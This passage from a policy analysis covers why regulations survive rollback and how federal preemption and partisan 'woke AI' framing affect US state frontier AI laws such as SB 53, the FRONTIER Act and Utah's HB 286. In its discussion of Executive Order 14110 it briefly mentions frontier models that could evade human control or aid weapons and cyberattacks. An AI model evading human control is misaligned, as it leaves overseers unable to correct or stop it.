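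These positions are closer than they look. According to regreport.info's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), the Federal Reserve conceded that stricter rules "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but thought they would probably have made the bank more resilient. Congress is also not solely responsible for the looser rules, since the Federal Reserve, as the Joint Economic Committee points out, kept broad power to apply stricter standards to any bank with more than $100 billion in assets.

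The aftermath of Silicon Valley Bank's failure weakened the case for treating mid-sized banks as harmless. The authorities guaranteed even the bank's uninsured deposits because they feared runs on other banks, using an exception meant for risks to the whole financial system. The core provision still applied to the largest banks, but a bank below the new size threshold had caused the kind of emergency the rules were meant to prevent.

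### Sustainability reports and company ownership

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive requires companies to report on their environmental and social impacts. A second directive, on due diligence, requires very large companies to look for human rights and environmental harms in their operations and supply chains. The EU scaled back both laws in a package called Omnibus I, which entered into force in March 2026. It was one of ten simplification packages the Commission proposed in 2025, according to White & Case's *Simplified, not abandoned*.

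The official aim of the EU's Omnibus I Directive was to reduce administrative burdens, and the main method was to cover fewer companies. Originally, a company had to report if it met two of three criteria: 250 employees, €50 million in turnover and €25 million in assets, according to JD Supra's *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal*. Now only companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover must report, according to Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026). DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive* reports that the due diligence duties for EU companies generally start at 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover.

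Smaller companies had also faced indirect costs, because large customers asked them for data for their own reports. The new law limits what a reporting company may demand from suppliers with fewer than 1,000 employees. This saves suppliers work but may leave gaps in the large companies' reports.

According to Arthur Cox's *Omnibus I Directive Published*, the reporting law's core objectives remain intact. Companies still in scope must apply "double materiality", which means reporting both how sustainability issues affect the business and how the business affects people and the environment. However, the package deleted the duty to adopt a climate transition plan, according to Particle.news' *EU Omnibus Directive Takes Effect March 18, Scaling Back CSRD and CSDDD* (2026). It therefore kept most of the law for investors who want comparable reports from the biggest companies, but removed the provision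 that mattered more to people who wanted those companies to change their climate policies. Member states have until 2027 to put most of the changes into national law, and until 2028 for those on due diligence, so the effects will take years to appear.

Congress could not make the same concession to small firms in the US Corporate Transparency Act. The act, passed in 2021, required most small companies to tell the Treasury who really owned them, so that criminals could not hide behind shell companies. Shell companies typically have few employees and little revenue, so exempting small firms would have exempted most of the companies the law was meant to expose. The act exempted many larger firms instead. Small businesses objected to the paperwork and challenged the act in court. In 2025 the Treasury stopped requiring any domestic companies to report and kept the requirement only for some foreign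 ones, which removed most of the core provision.

### Which features went with survival

| Case | Main cut | What remained | Had companies begun to comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley audits, 2010–2020 | Outside audits for smaller and newer companies | Managers' assessments for all, audits for most larger companies | Yes |
| Children's products, 2011 | Lead limit on existing stock, some products and tests | Lead limit and tests for most new products | Yes |
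| OSHA's minor rules, 1978 | 928 provisions | Health standards and inspections | Yes |
| Ergonomics, 2001 | The whole rule | Nothing | Full duties not yet due |
| Bank rules, 2018 | Automatic strict rules for mid-sized banks | Strict rules for the largest banks | Yes |
| EU sustainability, 2026 | Many companies, climate plans | Reporting and due diligence by the largest companies | Some |
| Company ownership, 2025 | Reporting by domestic companies | Reporting by some foreign companies | Many |

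Exempting smaller firms often helped the rest of a law survive, as it did with audits, children's products and bank rules. An exemption removes the most sympathetic opponents and leaves larger companies to argue against the law alone. It gives up little protection when most of the danger comes from large firms, but a great deal when it doesn't, as with the ownership law. Silicon Valley Bank falls between these cases, because it was smaller than the largest banks but big enough to spread panic.

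Core provisions were also more likely to survive if legislators or regulators could remove a costly provision without removing the rest. Section 404's audit was separate from the managers' assessment, so Congress could exempt small companies from the audit and still require the assessment. The effect of bundling therefore depends on how opponents attack the law. If its parts are distinct, an ordinary amendment can remove one and leave the others, but repeal removes them all.

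Organised beneficiaries had a mixed record of defending regulation. Unions helped stop the Schweiker bill in 1980, when they had a heavily Democratic House on their side, but could not save the ergonomics rule in 2001, when Republicans held the House and the White House. This fits Patashnik's view that organisation works best alongside influential allies.

A rule is probably more likely to survive once companies have spent money complying with it, because repeal can't recover that money. The fall in first-year audit costs suggests that compliance can also get cheaper as auditors and companies learn. Congress repealed the ergonomics rule before employers had to comply in full, and Colorado repealed its AI act before it took effect. But the Treasury dropped the ownership reporting requirement after many companies had already filed, so past spending is weak protection. Rules that take effect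 may also have had stronger support from the beginning.

A recent disaster helps a law pass but protects it less as time goes on. Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley soon after Enron collapsed. Eight years later, it gave the smallest companies their permanent exemption in the Dodd-Frank Act, the law it passed to tighten financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. Public anger about the financial crisis evidently did not stop legislators from relaxing a rule written in response to accounting fraud.

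These cases cannot show how much each feature contributed. There are only seven, they are famous partly because the fights were dramatic, and they leave out costly rules that nobody fought and bills that never became law. The result also depends on what counts as the core. In section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley, the managers' assessment survived everywhere, but thousands of companies were exempted from the outside check.

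Of these cases, OSHA's experience in the 1970s is the most relevant to whether backlash against one kind of rule spills over to another. Ridicule of its rules on toilet seats helped opponents attack an agency that also regulated carcinogens, and dropping the trivial rules gave the agency temporary relief. This is evidence for crowding out when the same institution is responsible for both kinds of rule. It is weaker evidence for a state that passes a hiring law and a frontier law separately. The deleted OSHA rules were also much less valuable than protection from discrimination.

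The audit and bank rules came to focus on large companies only after years of exemptions, whereas SB 53 focused on them from the start. Its sponsors therefore have less to concede, and opponents who want a lighter law must raise the thresholds further or cut the law's duties.

Temporary relief has often become permanent. The SEC's postponements for small companies ended in an exemption. The product safety commission decided not to enforce the lead limits against bicycles, and Congress later based its treatment of bicycles on that decision. The EU postponed parts of its sustainability laws in 2025 and cut them in 2026. Its delay of the AI Act's high-risk duties will not necessarily end the same way.

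## How federal preemption reaches frontier laws

Preemption is the most direct way for a backlash against harm-based rules to bring down frontier rules too. A state legislature that repeals its hiring law leaves its frontier law in place, but Congress could displace both with one sentence. Since 2025, members of Congress, the president and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) have all tried to limit state AI laws. These efforts had not produced a preemption statute by December 2026, but the proposals had changed a great deal. The early ones threatened every kind of state AI law, while the main House bills of 2026 focus on how developers build models and manage catastrophic risk. The bills' sponsors say state rules on the use of AI would survive.

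### The patchwork complaint

Supporters of preemption usually begin by objecting to the number of states writing their own AI laws. In March 2026, Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, criticized a "patchwork of state laws that has hindered AI innovation" (*Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The technology trade group CCIA made the same argument in Connecticut, where it asked the governor to veto SB 5, a broad AI law, because it risked "a fragmented regulatory environment". He signed it anyway, according to Broadband Breakfast. Defeats like this give trade groups a reason to seek federal preemption instead of fighting bills state by state.

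Keith reported that CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, argued for uniform rules at a Washington panel on 1 December 2026. Schruers pointed to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect or keep to do so. He also worried that states would define AI products differently. He thought such inconsistencies hurt small businesses most, and that some services may leave states where compliance becomes too difficult. He wanted one approach that companies could follow everywhere, and said that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective."

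The patchwork argument is much stronger for laws on the use of AI than for the frontier laws that states have passed so far. Schruers has a good point about age checks, because a company cannot resolve conflicting duties by spending more. But his examples were not about catastrophic risk, and SB 53 places no duties on small businesses. The state frontier laws are also unusually similar. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes the transparency provisions of New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as "substantially identical" to California's. So a laboratory can reuse most of one safety framework in all three states, although Illinois also requires an audit and future laws may differ more.

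### Attempts to stop every kind of state AI law

The broadest proposal was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which its supporters put into a budget bill in 2025. According to Bullock, it would have preempted all state AI laws except generally applicable ones and replaced them with "essentially nothing". Generally applicable laws, such as fraud statutes, bind people whether or not they use AI. The moratorium would have preempted both Colorado's hiring rules and a future frontier law, even though different legislatures wrote them for different reasons.

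On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The vote showed that a long ban with no federal replacement had almost no open support by then. It is weaker evidence about whether senators would accept a shorter or narrower ban, particularly one that came with federal rules. Later that year, an attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill also failed.

President Trump then tried to act without Congress. A president cannot repeal a state law, so Executive Order 14365 relies on lawsuits and withholding federal money. It directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to fight state AI laws in court. States with "onerous" AI laws also lose eligibility for non-deployment funds from BEAD, a federal broadband programme. These funds are for purposes other than building networks.

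Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, replied that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast. He is right that the order leaves state laws in force. The task force has to persuade a court, which the Justice Department has yet to do in xAI's suit against Colorado. A state can also keep its law and give up the money.

The order could still deter legislators from passing new laws. It criticised Colorado's act by name, but its term "onerous" could describe either a hiring law or a frontier law. A legislator considering a frontier bill has to guess whether passing it would cost the state broadband money or provoke a federal lawsuit. The White House's letter against Utah's frontier bill, two months after the order, gave legislators elsewhere reason to worry. Backlash against discrimination rules could plausibly spill over to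 frontier laws in this way, but the effect is hard to observe because bills that are never introduced leave no record.

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework has no legal force, but it describes what the administration wants to replace state laws with. A minimal federal standard might require less of laboratories than SB 53 does. Schruers welcomed the framework's emphasis on American leadership. EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

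On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement that treats Colorado's 2024 act and similar laws as "impliedly preempted" wherever they conflict with federal regulation. Under implied preemption, a court sets aside a state law that conflicts with federal law, even though Congress never wrote a preemption clause. EPIC objected that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement mainly explains how an agency interprets the law, so the FTC's theory would need a court's agreement to have much effect.

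Frontier laws seem less exposed to this theory than Colorado's law. To use it against SB 53, the FTC would have to identify a federal scheme that conflicts with publishing a safety framework or reporting an incident. Such a conflict is hard to find because Congress has not passed a frontier law.

### A ban on state rules about development

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had supported the moratorium and spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had new hacking abilities. The draft came days after President Trump signed an order on AI safety and cybersecurity, although Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the White House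 had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

Unlike the moratorium, the draft offered federal rules in place of state ones. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They would also have to hire outside auditors licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that would get up to $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Some of the transparency provisions came almost word for word from SB 53. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft changed other details, including the penalties and the definition of a critical safety incident.

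In return, for three years states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". According to the sponsors' summary, the ban would exempt generally applicable laws, common-law remedies such as negligence suits, and laws on the use or deployment of AI.

According to its sponsors, the draft reversed the effect of the moratorium. It would have left most of Colorado's rules in place, because an employer that ranks applicants with software is using AI. It would have preempted SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois, because a laboratory that trains a model and tests it for dangerous abilities is developing AI. Businesses had complained most about the cost of harm-based laws, but the draft would have removed the laws that bind a few laboratories.

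The sponsors had a federal replacement for state frontier laws but none for state laws on hiring or housing, so they could have written the draft this way without disliking frontier rules. A Democratic sponsor would also have found it much harder to give up civil rights protections in exchange for audits of AI labs. The complaint about fifty sets of state rules helped put preemption on the agenda, but the bargain between the sponsors determined which laws it would cover.

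### What "specifically regulating" might mean

Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thinks the draft would reach well beyond frontier laws. The draft defines development as what a developer does before deployment, including choosing a model's training objectives, training or fine-tuning it, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. Many rules about a finished product affect at least one of those decisions. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* also questions where the line between development and deployment falls.

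No existing preemption statute contains the phrase "specifically regulating", so Bullock compares it with phrases that courts have interpreted. A ban on state laws "relating to" AI would cover any law with a connection to AI. The federal law on spam email is narrower and preempts only laws that "expressly" regulate its subject, so a court looks at what the state law names. Bullock expects courts to read the draft's phrase as falling between these two. They would probably ask whether a law has the effect of regulating development, however the law describes itself.

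Bullock draws on *National Meat Association v. Harris*, a Supreme Court case about a California ban on selling meat from inhumanely treated pigs. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. California argued in effect that it was regulating sales, but the Court found that the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". Otherwise, a state could regulate any slaughterhouse practice by banning the sale of the resulting meat. Bullock acknowledges that the federal meat law has broader preemption wording than the draft, so the comparison is suggestive but not decisive.

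A state might forbid companies to offer children a chatbot that encourages self-harm. Such a law regulates a product in use, but if a company can comply only by retraining the model, a court might treat the law as a rule for developers. Bullock includes Idaho's chatbot law among these uncertain cases.

He thinks the draft would "almost certainly" preempt several other laws. One is Texas's HB 149, which among other things prohibits developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. Another is California's AB 2013, which makes developers of generative AI publish information about their training data. His list also includes Colorado's SB 26-189, the replacement for the 2024 act, and some of California's privacy regulations on automated decisions.

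Colorado's law is the most doubtful entry. Most of its duties fall on deployers, once the software is in use. The vendor's duty to supply documents is closer to development, but the draft's definition does not list describing a model. A court might remove the vendor's duty and leave the rest. If Bullock is right about the whole law, however, the sponsors spared far fewer harm-based rules than they claimed.

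Bullock worries more about laws that do not exist yet. He expects the risks to become harder to deny as models improve, which would let states pass laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that were politically unrealistic in 2026. The draft would block those too. Congress passes AI laws so rarely that he fears the 2026 rules would stay in place indefinitely.

### The case for a one-to-one trade

Bullock would accept preemption if each federal duty displaced only state duties of the same kind. Federal requirements for audits and incident reports would replace the matching state requirements, and states could still legislate on everything else. He thinks most AI safety advocates and many child safety advocates would then support the bill or stay neutral.

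Bullock wants federal rules because states have limited capacity to run complex programmes. Under Illinois's law, laboratories choose and pay their own auditors. Bullock expects auditors to compete by being undemanding, since a laboratory can switch to another auditor. A federal agency could set minimum standards for audits and revoke the licence of an auditor that ignored them. In California, xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing what he calls a barebones framework, and the state has no realistic way to demand more detail. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could set minimum standards for the quality of such documents.

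The weakness of this argument is that it depends on a federal agency being willing to use its powers. Bullock admits that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. State laws protect against a passive federal regulator, and preemption would remove that protection just as Congress created the regulator. Bullock replies that a later official who took the risks seriously would still have the legal powers. He still concludes that the draft would do more harm than good as written, even though it contained the best federal framework anyone had proposed.

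### Opposition to the June draft

The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It complained that the bill "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Bullock found this criticism unconvincing because most rival bills in Congress were much less ambitious. Roll Call reports that a safety group also thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Labour groups and parts of industry and civil society opposed it too, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

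On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, warning that the technology industry "will almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court to strike down state measures", according to Broadband Breakfast. Their fear fits Bullock's reading of the draft. If the meaning of "specifically regulating" is unclear, a company can challenge a chatbot law or a hiring law and make the state pay to defend it. Even an unsuccessful challenge could delay enforcement or discourage other states.

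Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote his state's frontier bill, was one of the signatories. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at the December panel. Fiefia would leave cross-border catastrophic risks to the federal government, but he wants states to keep their authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. A one-to-one trade would achieve much of that division.

### The FRONTIER Act's narrower clause

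The sponsors responded to seven weeks of feedback by narrowing the bill's preemption and sharpening its rules on audits and reporting, according to a press release from Trahan's office on Capitol Releases. They introduced the revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July with the same four co-sponsors, two from each party. Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", but still wanted some flaws fixed.

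The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) no longer mentions state laws on AI development in general. It bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate deployers and users, protect minors, apply general laws to AI and set rules for their own agencies. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says the clause targets closely related laws and names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The sponsors had therefore moved close to a one-to-one trade.

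The federal duties would be stricter than California's. A large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would need a yearly outside audit of whether it follows its framework. For the largest developers, a federally licensed organisation would also have to judge whether the safeguards were good enough. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. California would lose its own rules but could help enforce the federal ones, because state attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue for fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

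The preemption clause is still broader than the federal duties it accompanies. The duties apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, while the clause protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model. If researchers found that a much smaller model could help design a biological weapon, no state could make its developer publish safety tests, and the Act would not do so either. The Commerce Department could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. Developers no longer covered by the federal duties after an increase would still be protected from state rules.

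The clause on incident reporting is also loosely worded. The clauses on transparency and audits refer to catastrophic risks, but this one covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", with no such limit. It could preempt a state law requiring the maker of a medical model to report errors that injured patients. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, warned that drafting problems might extend the clause to laws protecting patients and consumers.

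ARI raised two other objections. First, preemption would begin immediately, but the new market for licensed evaluators would take years to develop. Large developers would also have up to a year to publish their first federal framework, so SB 53's requirement could disappear months before its replacement applied. Second, the clause has no expiry date. The June draft would have blocked more state laws than the FRONTIER Act, but only for three years. Because models change quickly, the missing expiry date seems the more serious flaw for frontier rules, though Congress could fix it with one sentence.

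The meaning of "new" is also open to argument. California could claim that SB 53's duties are not new because they predate the federal act. The sponsors' summary shows that they intended to displace SB 53, so "new" probably means additional to the federal requirements. But a court would start with the statute's text and might give the summary little weight.

### Four state laws under each instrument

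The table applies each instrument to four state laws as if all of them were already in force. No court has interpreted any of the bills, so their entries are predictions.

| Instrument | Colorado SB 26-189 (automated decisions) | California SB 53 (frontier) | California AB 2013 (training data) | Illinois SB 315 (frontier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
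| Executive Order 14365 | In force, but open to lawsuits and loss of funds | Same | Same | Same |
| White House framework, March 2026 | No legal effect | No legal effect | No legal effect | No legal effect |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Disputed; Bullock expects preemption | Mostly displaced | Probably displaced | Mostly displaced |
| FTC's proposed statement, July 2026 | Overridden where it conflicts with federal law, if courts agree | No obvious conflict | Unclear | No obvious conflict |
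| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Survives | Mostly displaced | Probably survives | Mostly displaced |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Survives | Survives where more protective | Probably survives | Survives where more protective |

The two House bills would affect AB 2013 differently. The June draft could preempt it, because training is part of development and AB 2013 regulates training data. The FRONTIER Act would block disclosure rules about training only if the disclosure relates to catastrophic risk, and AB 2013 has other purposes. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive the FRONTIER Act too, because they fall outside the three areas it would preempt.

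Either the moratorium or the FRONTIER Act would cut the number of state frontier laws to nearly zero, but only the moratorium would have left laboratories without comparable duties. It would have removed SB 53 without replacing it. The FRONTIER Act would subject laboratories to audits and emergency orders that California does not impose, so counting state laws can make the Act look worse for frontier rules than it is.

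### From a ceiling to a floor

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act sets a ceiling in its three areas, meaning states may not demand more than federal law does. On 19 November 2026 Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would set a floor instead, leaving more protective state laws in force. According to Politico (Lau and colleagues), her revision would also expand incident reporting and create disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build new models largely without people. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

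The midterm elections had strengthened her position. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. On 18 November, House Democrats chose Ted Lieu of California as caucus chair, their fourth-highest post. Lieu accepts that a reasonable federal standard could displace state rules, but he would reject a bill that made the federal standard a ceiling that states could not exceed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). He is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure, which would also set a floor.

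A floor gives industry much less of what it wants. If California and New York each add stricter duties, an AI company must follow both states' laws as well as the federal act. Displacing weaker state laws helps the company little, since meeting the federal standard will often satisfy them anyway. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted in support of the bill in July, when the bill still had a ceiling.

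"More protective" is also hard to apply because which law is more protective can depend on the company. SB 53 puts its heavier duties on frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue the previous year, while the FRONTIER Act as introduced also uses AI spending as a criterion. A hypothetical company that trains a model above the computing threshold, earns $600 million a year and spends $300 million a year on AI, or $900 million over three years, would need a safety framework under SB 53 but not under the federal act. A second company with $100 million in yearly revenue and $2 billion in AI spending would need one under the federal act but not under SB 53.

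Trahan could avoid much of this problem by having courts compare individual duties rather than whole laws and keeping any state duty that covers a company the federal act leaves out. She has not released the full text, so we don't yet know which test she will choose. Butler would rather Congress match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts as they normally do. States would then have less need to add their own rules, but only if Congress kept its standard up to date.

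LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the bill pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, but their 56 senators are four short of the 60 that most bills need to overcome a filibuster. President Trump can also veto a bill he considers too burdensome. Democrats can probably block a federal ceiling on state rules, but they need Republican votes to pass a federal floor. Unless the two parties agree, the state frontier laws will remain in force, and states will still face the executive order's threat of lawsuits and lost funds.

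## How party politics labels the two kinds of rule

Backlash can also spread through party labels. Few legislators study every AI bill closely, and many take their cue from who else supports it. If Republicans see rules against algorithmic discrimination as a Democratic cause, some may see every AI rule that way, including a rule about biological weapons. A party label can reduce support for a bill before any law exists, because legislators who fear the label will not vote for the bill.

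A label passes most easily when one politician puts both kinds of rule in one document. President Biden did this in October 2023.

### What Executive Order 14110 bundled

Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) listed eight principles for AI policy. The first was that AI must be safe and secure, and the fourth was that AI policy must serve "equity and civil rights".

The order's frontier provisions concerned "dual-use foundation models", large general models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control. Biden told the Commerce Secretary to require their developers to report training plans, security measures and safety test results. Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the number California later used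 in SB 53. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report those clusters.

Most of the equity provisions gave instructions to federal agencies. The Labor Secretary had a year to publish guidance for federal contractors on discrimination by hiring software, and the housing department had 180 days to issue guidance on tenant screening. Biden only encouraged financial regulators to have lenders check their models for bias. Some of this work led to binding rules. Defense One (2024) mentions a final rule that applied nondiscrimination requirements for health programmes to AI.

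| | Equity provisions | Frontier provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Risks named | Bias in hiring, housing, lending and benefits | Weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control |
| Who had to act | Mostly federal agencies | Commerce Department, then developers |
| Effect on companies | Mostly indirect, through guidance and existing civil rights law | Direct, through reports required under the Defense Production Act |

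The frontier provisions therefore put the more direct burden on AI companies, although they affected far fewer of them.

### How fairness became "woke AI"

At a rally in Iowa that December, within about two months of the order, Donald Trump promised to cancel it and to ban the use of AI "to censor the speech of American citizens", according to The Washington Times (2024). In July 2024 the Republican platform, quoted by Fortune (2024), promised to repeal the order, saying it held back innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI development. The platform did not name the ideas, but the equity principle was an obvious target.

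Critics use "woke" for progressive views on race, sex and identity. Elon Musk, who was advising Trump, had warned of "woke AI" with liberal biases, according to Fortune (2025). In July 2025, Trump signed an order with the phrase in its title, the White House's *Executive Order 14319* (2025), "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It attacks diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a name for efforts to improve the representation and treatment of disadvantaged groups. According to the order, DEI in AI includes distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how often groups appear in a model's output, building in concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, and discriminating by race or sex.

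Trump's examples included an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings, and a chatbot's answer that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It does not cover private purchases.

These examples have little to do with laws that make employers check whether their hiring software rejects too many older applicants, but the order's definition of DEI is broad enough to connect the two. On this view, an employer that adjusts its software to narrow the gap between two groups is changing accurate results to suit an ideology. The December 2025 order against state AI laws made the connection explicit with a section headed "Preemption of State Laws Mandating Deceptive Conduct in AI Models" (White House's *Executive Order No. 14365*). The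 Justice Department's case against Colorado's act rested on a similar idea.

The label gave opponents an argument that would apply even if compliance were free. The same is true of Governor Polis's objection to regulating unintentional discrimination.

### The revocation in January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. It opens with an attack on DEI and then complains about border and climate policy. The AI order comes near the end of the list, between an order on COVID vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions over violence in the West Bank, and Trump gave no reason specific to AI for revoking it.

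He gave some reasons three days later in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It also required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered American dominance in AI. According to Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation, quoted in Fortune, agencies had already frozen work on Biden's AI policies by then.

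One line in a list of rescissions removed the legal basis for both the reporting duties for powerful models and the equity provisions, which is bundling in its simplest form. A related measure with its own legal basis survived. Biden's order had amended a 2015 order on foreign cyberattacks, and Trump told Congress in March 2025 that the national emergency declared in the 2015 order was still in effect (White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025)).

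### Whether the equity provisions caused it

Several official texts suggest that Republicans objected to Biden's AI order partly on ideological grounds. The Republican platform complained of left-wing ideas, the order revoking it opened with DEI, and Trump told agencies to carry out the revocations by ending "radical DEI ideology". The Council on Foreign Relations summarised the administration's case as a complaint that Biden's order both overburdened companies and reflected ideological bias.

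However, the administration's own explanation emphasized regulatory burden more than ideological bias. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025) complained of "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" and "unnecessary government control over the development of AI". It mentioned ideological bias later, in one sentence. The complaint about control over development fits the reporting duties much better than it fits guidance on tenant screening.

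Some people welcomed the revocation because they disliked the frontier provisions. Bob Gourley, a former chief technology officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, celebrated the end of "the EO the AI doomers & decels worked so hard to put in place", according to The Washington Times (2025). "Doomers" are people who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe, and "decels" want to slow it down. Frontier safety therefore already had a hostile label that did not come from fairness rules.

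In *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI executive order*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argues that Biden claimed "so much unilateral authority over AI policy" that he politicised the subject and derailed bipartisan work in Congress. If Thierer is right, an order from Biden about frontier models alone would have met much the same reaction. His institute also attacked Colorado's act, so he may have been unsympathetic to such rules in any form, and nobody can know whether Congress would have legislated. But he is right that Biden's use of an executive order mattered, because a new president can cancel an order without Congress but cannot repeal a statute that way.

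Trump could also have cut the equity provisions and kept the reporting duties for powerful models. He took roughly this approach with two Biden-era memoranda on how agencies buy and govern AI, which he told officials to revise within 60 days. Neither of his January orders kept or replaced the reporting duties. This may mean that he objected to them, or only that nobody considered the parts of one order separately in a list of 78. Either way, he would probably have revoked the order even without the equity provisions, because it was Biden's and he had promised to cancel it. The provisions did give him a slogan against the order, and they may have discouraged Republicans who liked safety testing from defending it.

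### A Republican frontier bill in Utah

Utah's HB 286 is a better test of the label because a Republican, Doug Fiefia, wrote it and it did not deal with discrimination. Fiefia was a sales manager at Google and at the business software company Workday before he entered the legislature in 2025.

His bill closely resembled SB 53. According to Broadband Breakfast, it used much the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, and it required safety plans, incident reports within 15 days and protection for whistleblowers. The main addition was a child protection plan, which a large developer would have needed if its chatbot had a million monthly users and was likely to reach minors.

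Conservatives could defend this bill on conservative grounds. The Washington Examiner's *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), an opinion article, points out that it created no new agency, did not micromanage technical design and gave trial lawyers no private right of action. Whistleblowers are a small exception to the last point, but members of the public could not have sued.

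A House committee approved the bill unanimously. Then, on 12 February 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent Utah a one-sentence memo (White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026)). It called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to "the Administration's AI Agenda", but named no provisions. Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* (2026) made the memo public three days later. Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for* reports that officials had also spoken to Fiefia several times, urging him to drop the bill and telling him that no changes would help. Michael McKell, the bill's Republican sponsor in the state Senate, said the White House had raised national security concerns. KUER (2026), a Utah radio station, reports that he did not explain them when asked.

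The word "unfixable" probably meant that the White House objected to any state regulating frontier developers. If it had only found the bill too expensive or too ideological, Fiefia could have amended it. The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 supports this reading. According to AP, the White House wrote there that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", and David Sacks, its AI adviser, presented the framework as a response to "50 different state regulatory regimes".

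The bill then failed. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, said in Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) that the memo "created enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it". Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill died in the Senate, but Utah News Dispatch reported during the session that the House had "circled" it, which in Utah means setting a bill aside on the floor without a vote.

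Utah News Dispatch reported that other AI bills, on sexual deepfakes and on chatbots that simulate relationships, were still advancing in the same session. A Republican legislature moved these harm-based rules forward while the frontier bill stalled. The "woke" label therefore applies to rules about discrimination, not to every rule about present harms. Republicans have often been willing to regulate AI when the victims are children.

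The label may still have hurt HB 286 indirectly. *The White House is wrong* (2026), an opinion article from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, says the administration defended its December 2025 order as an answer to "woke" rules in Democratic states and promised not to use it against child safety laws. The article accuses the White House of breaking that promise in Utah. On this account, anger about discrimination rules helped justify a policy that the White House then used against a Republican frontier bill.

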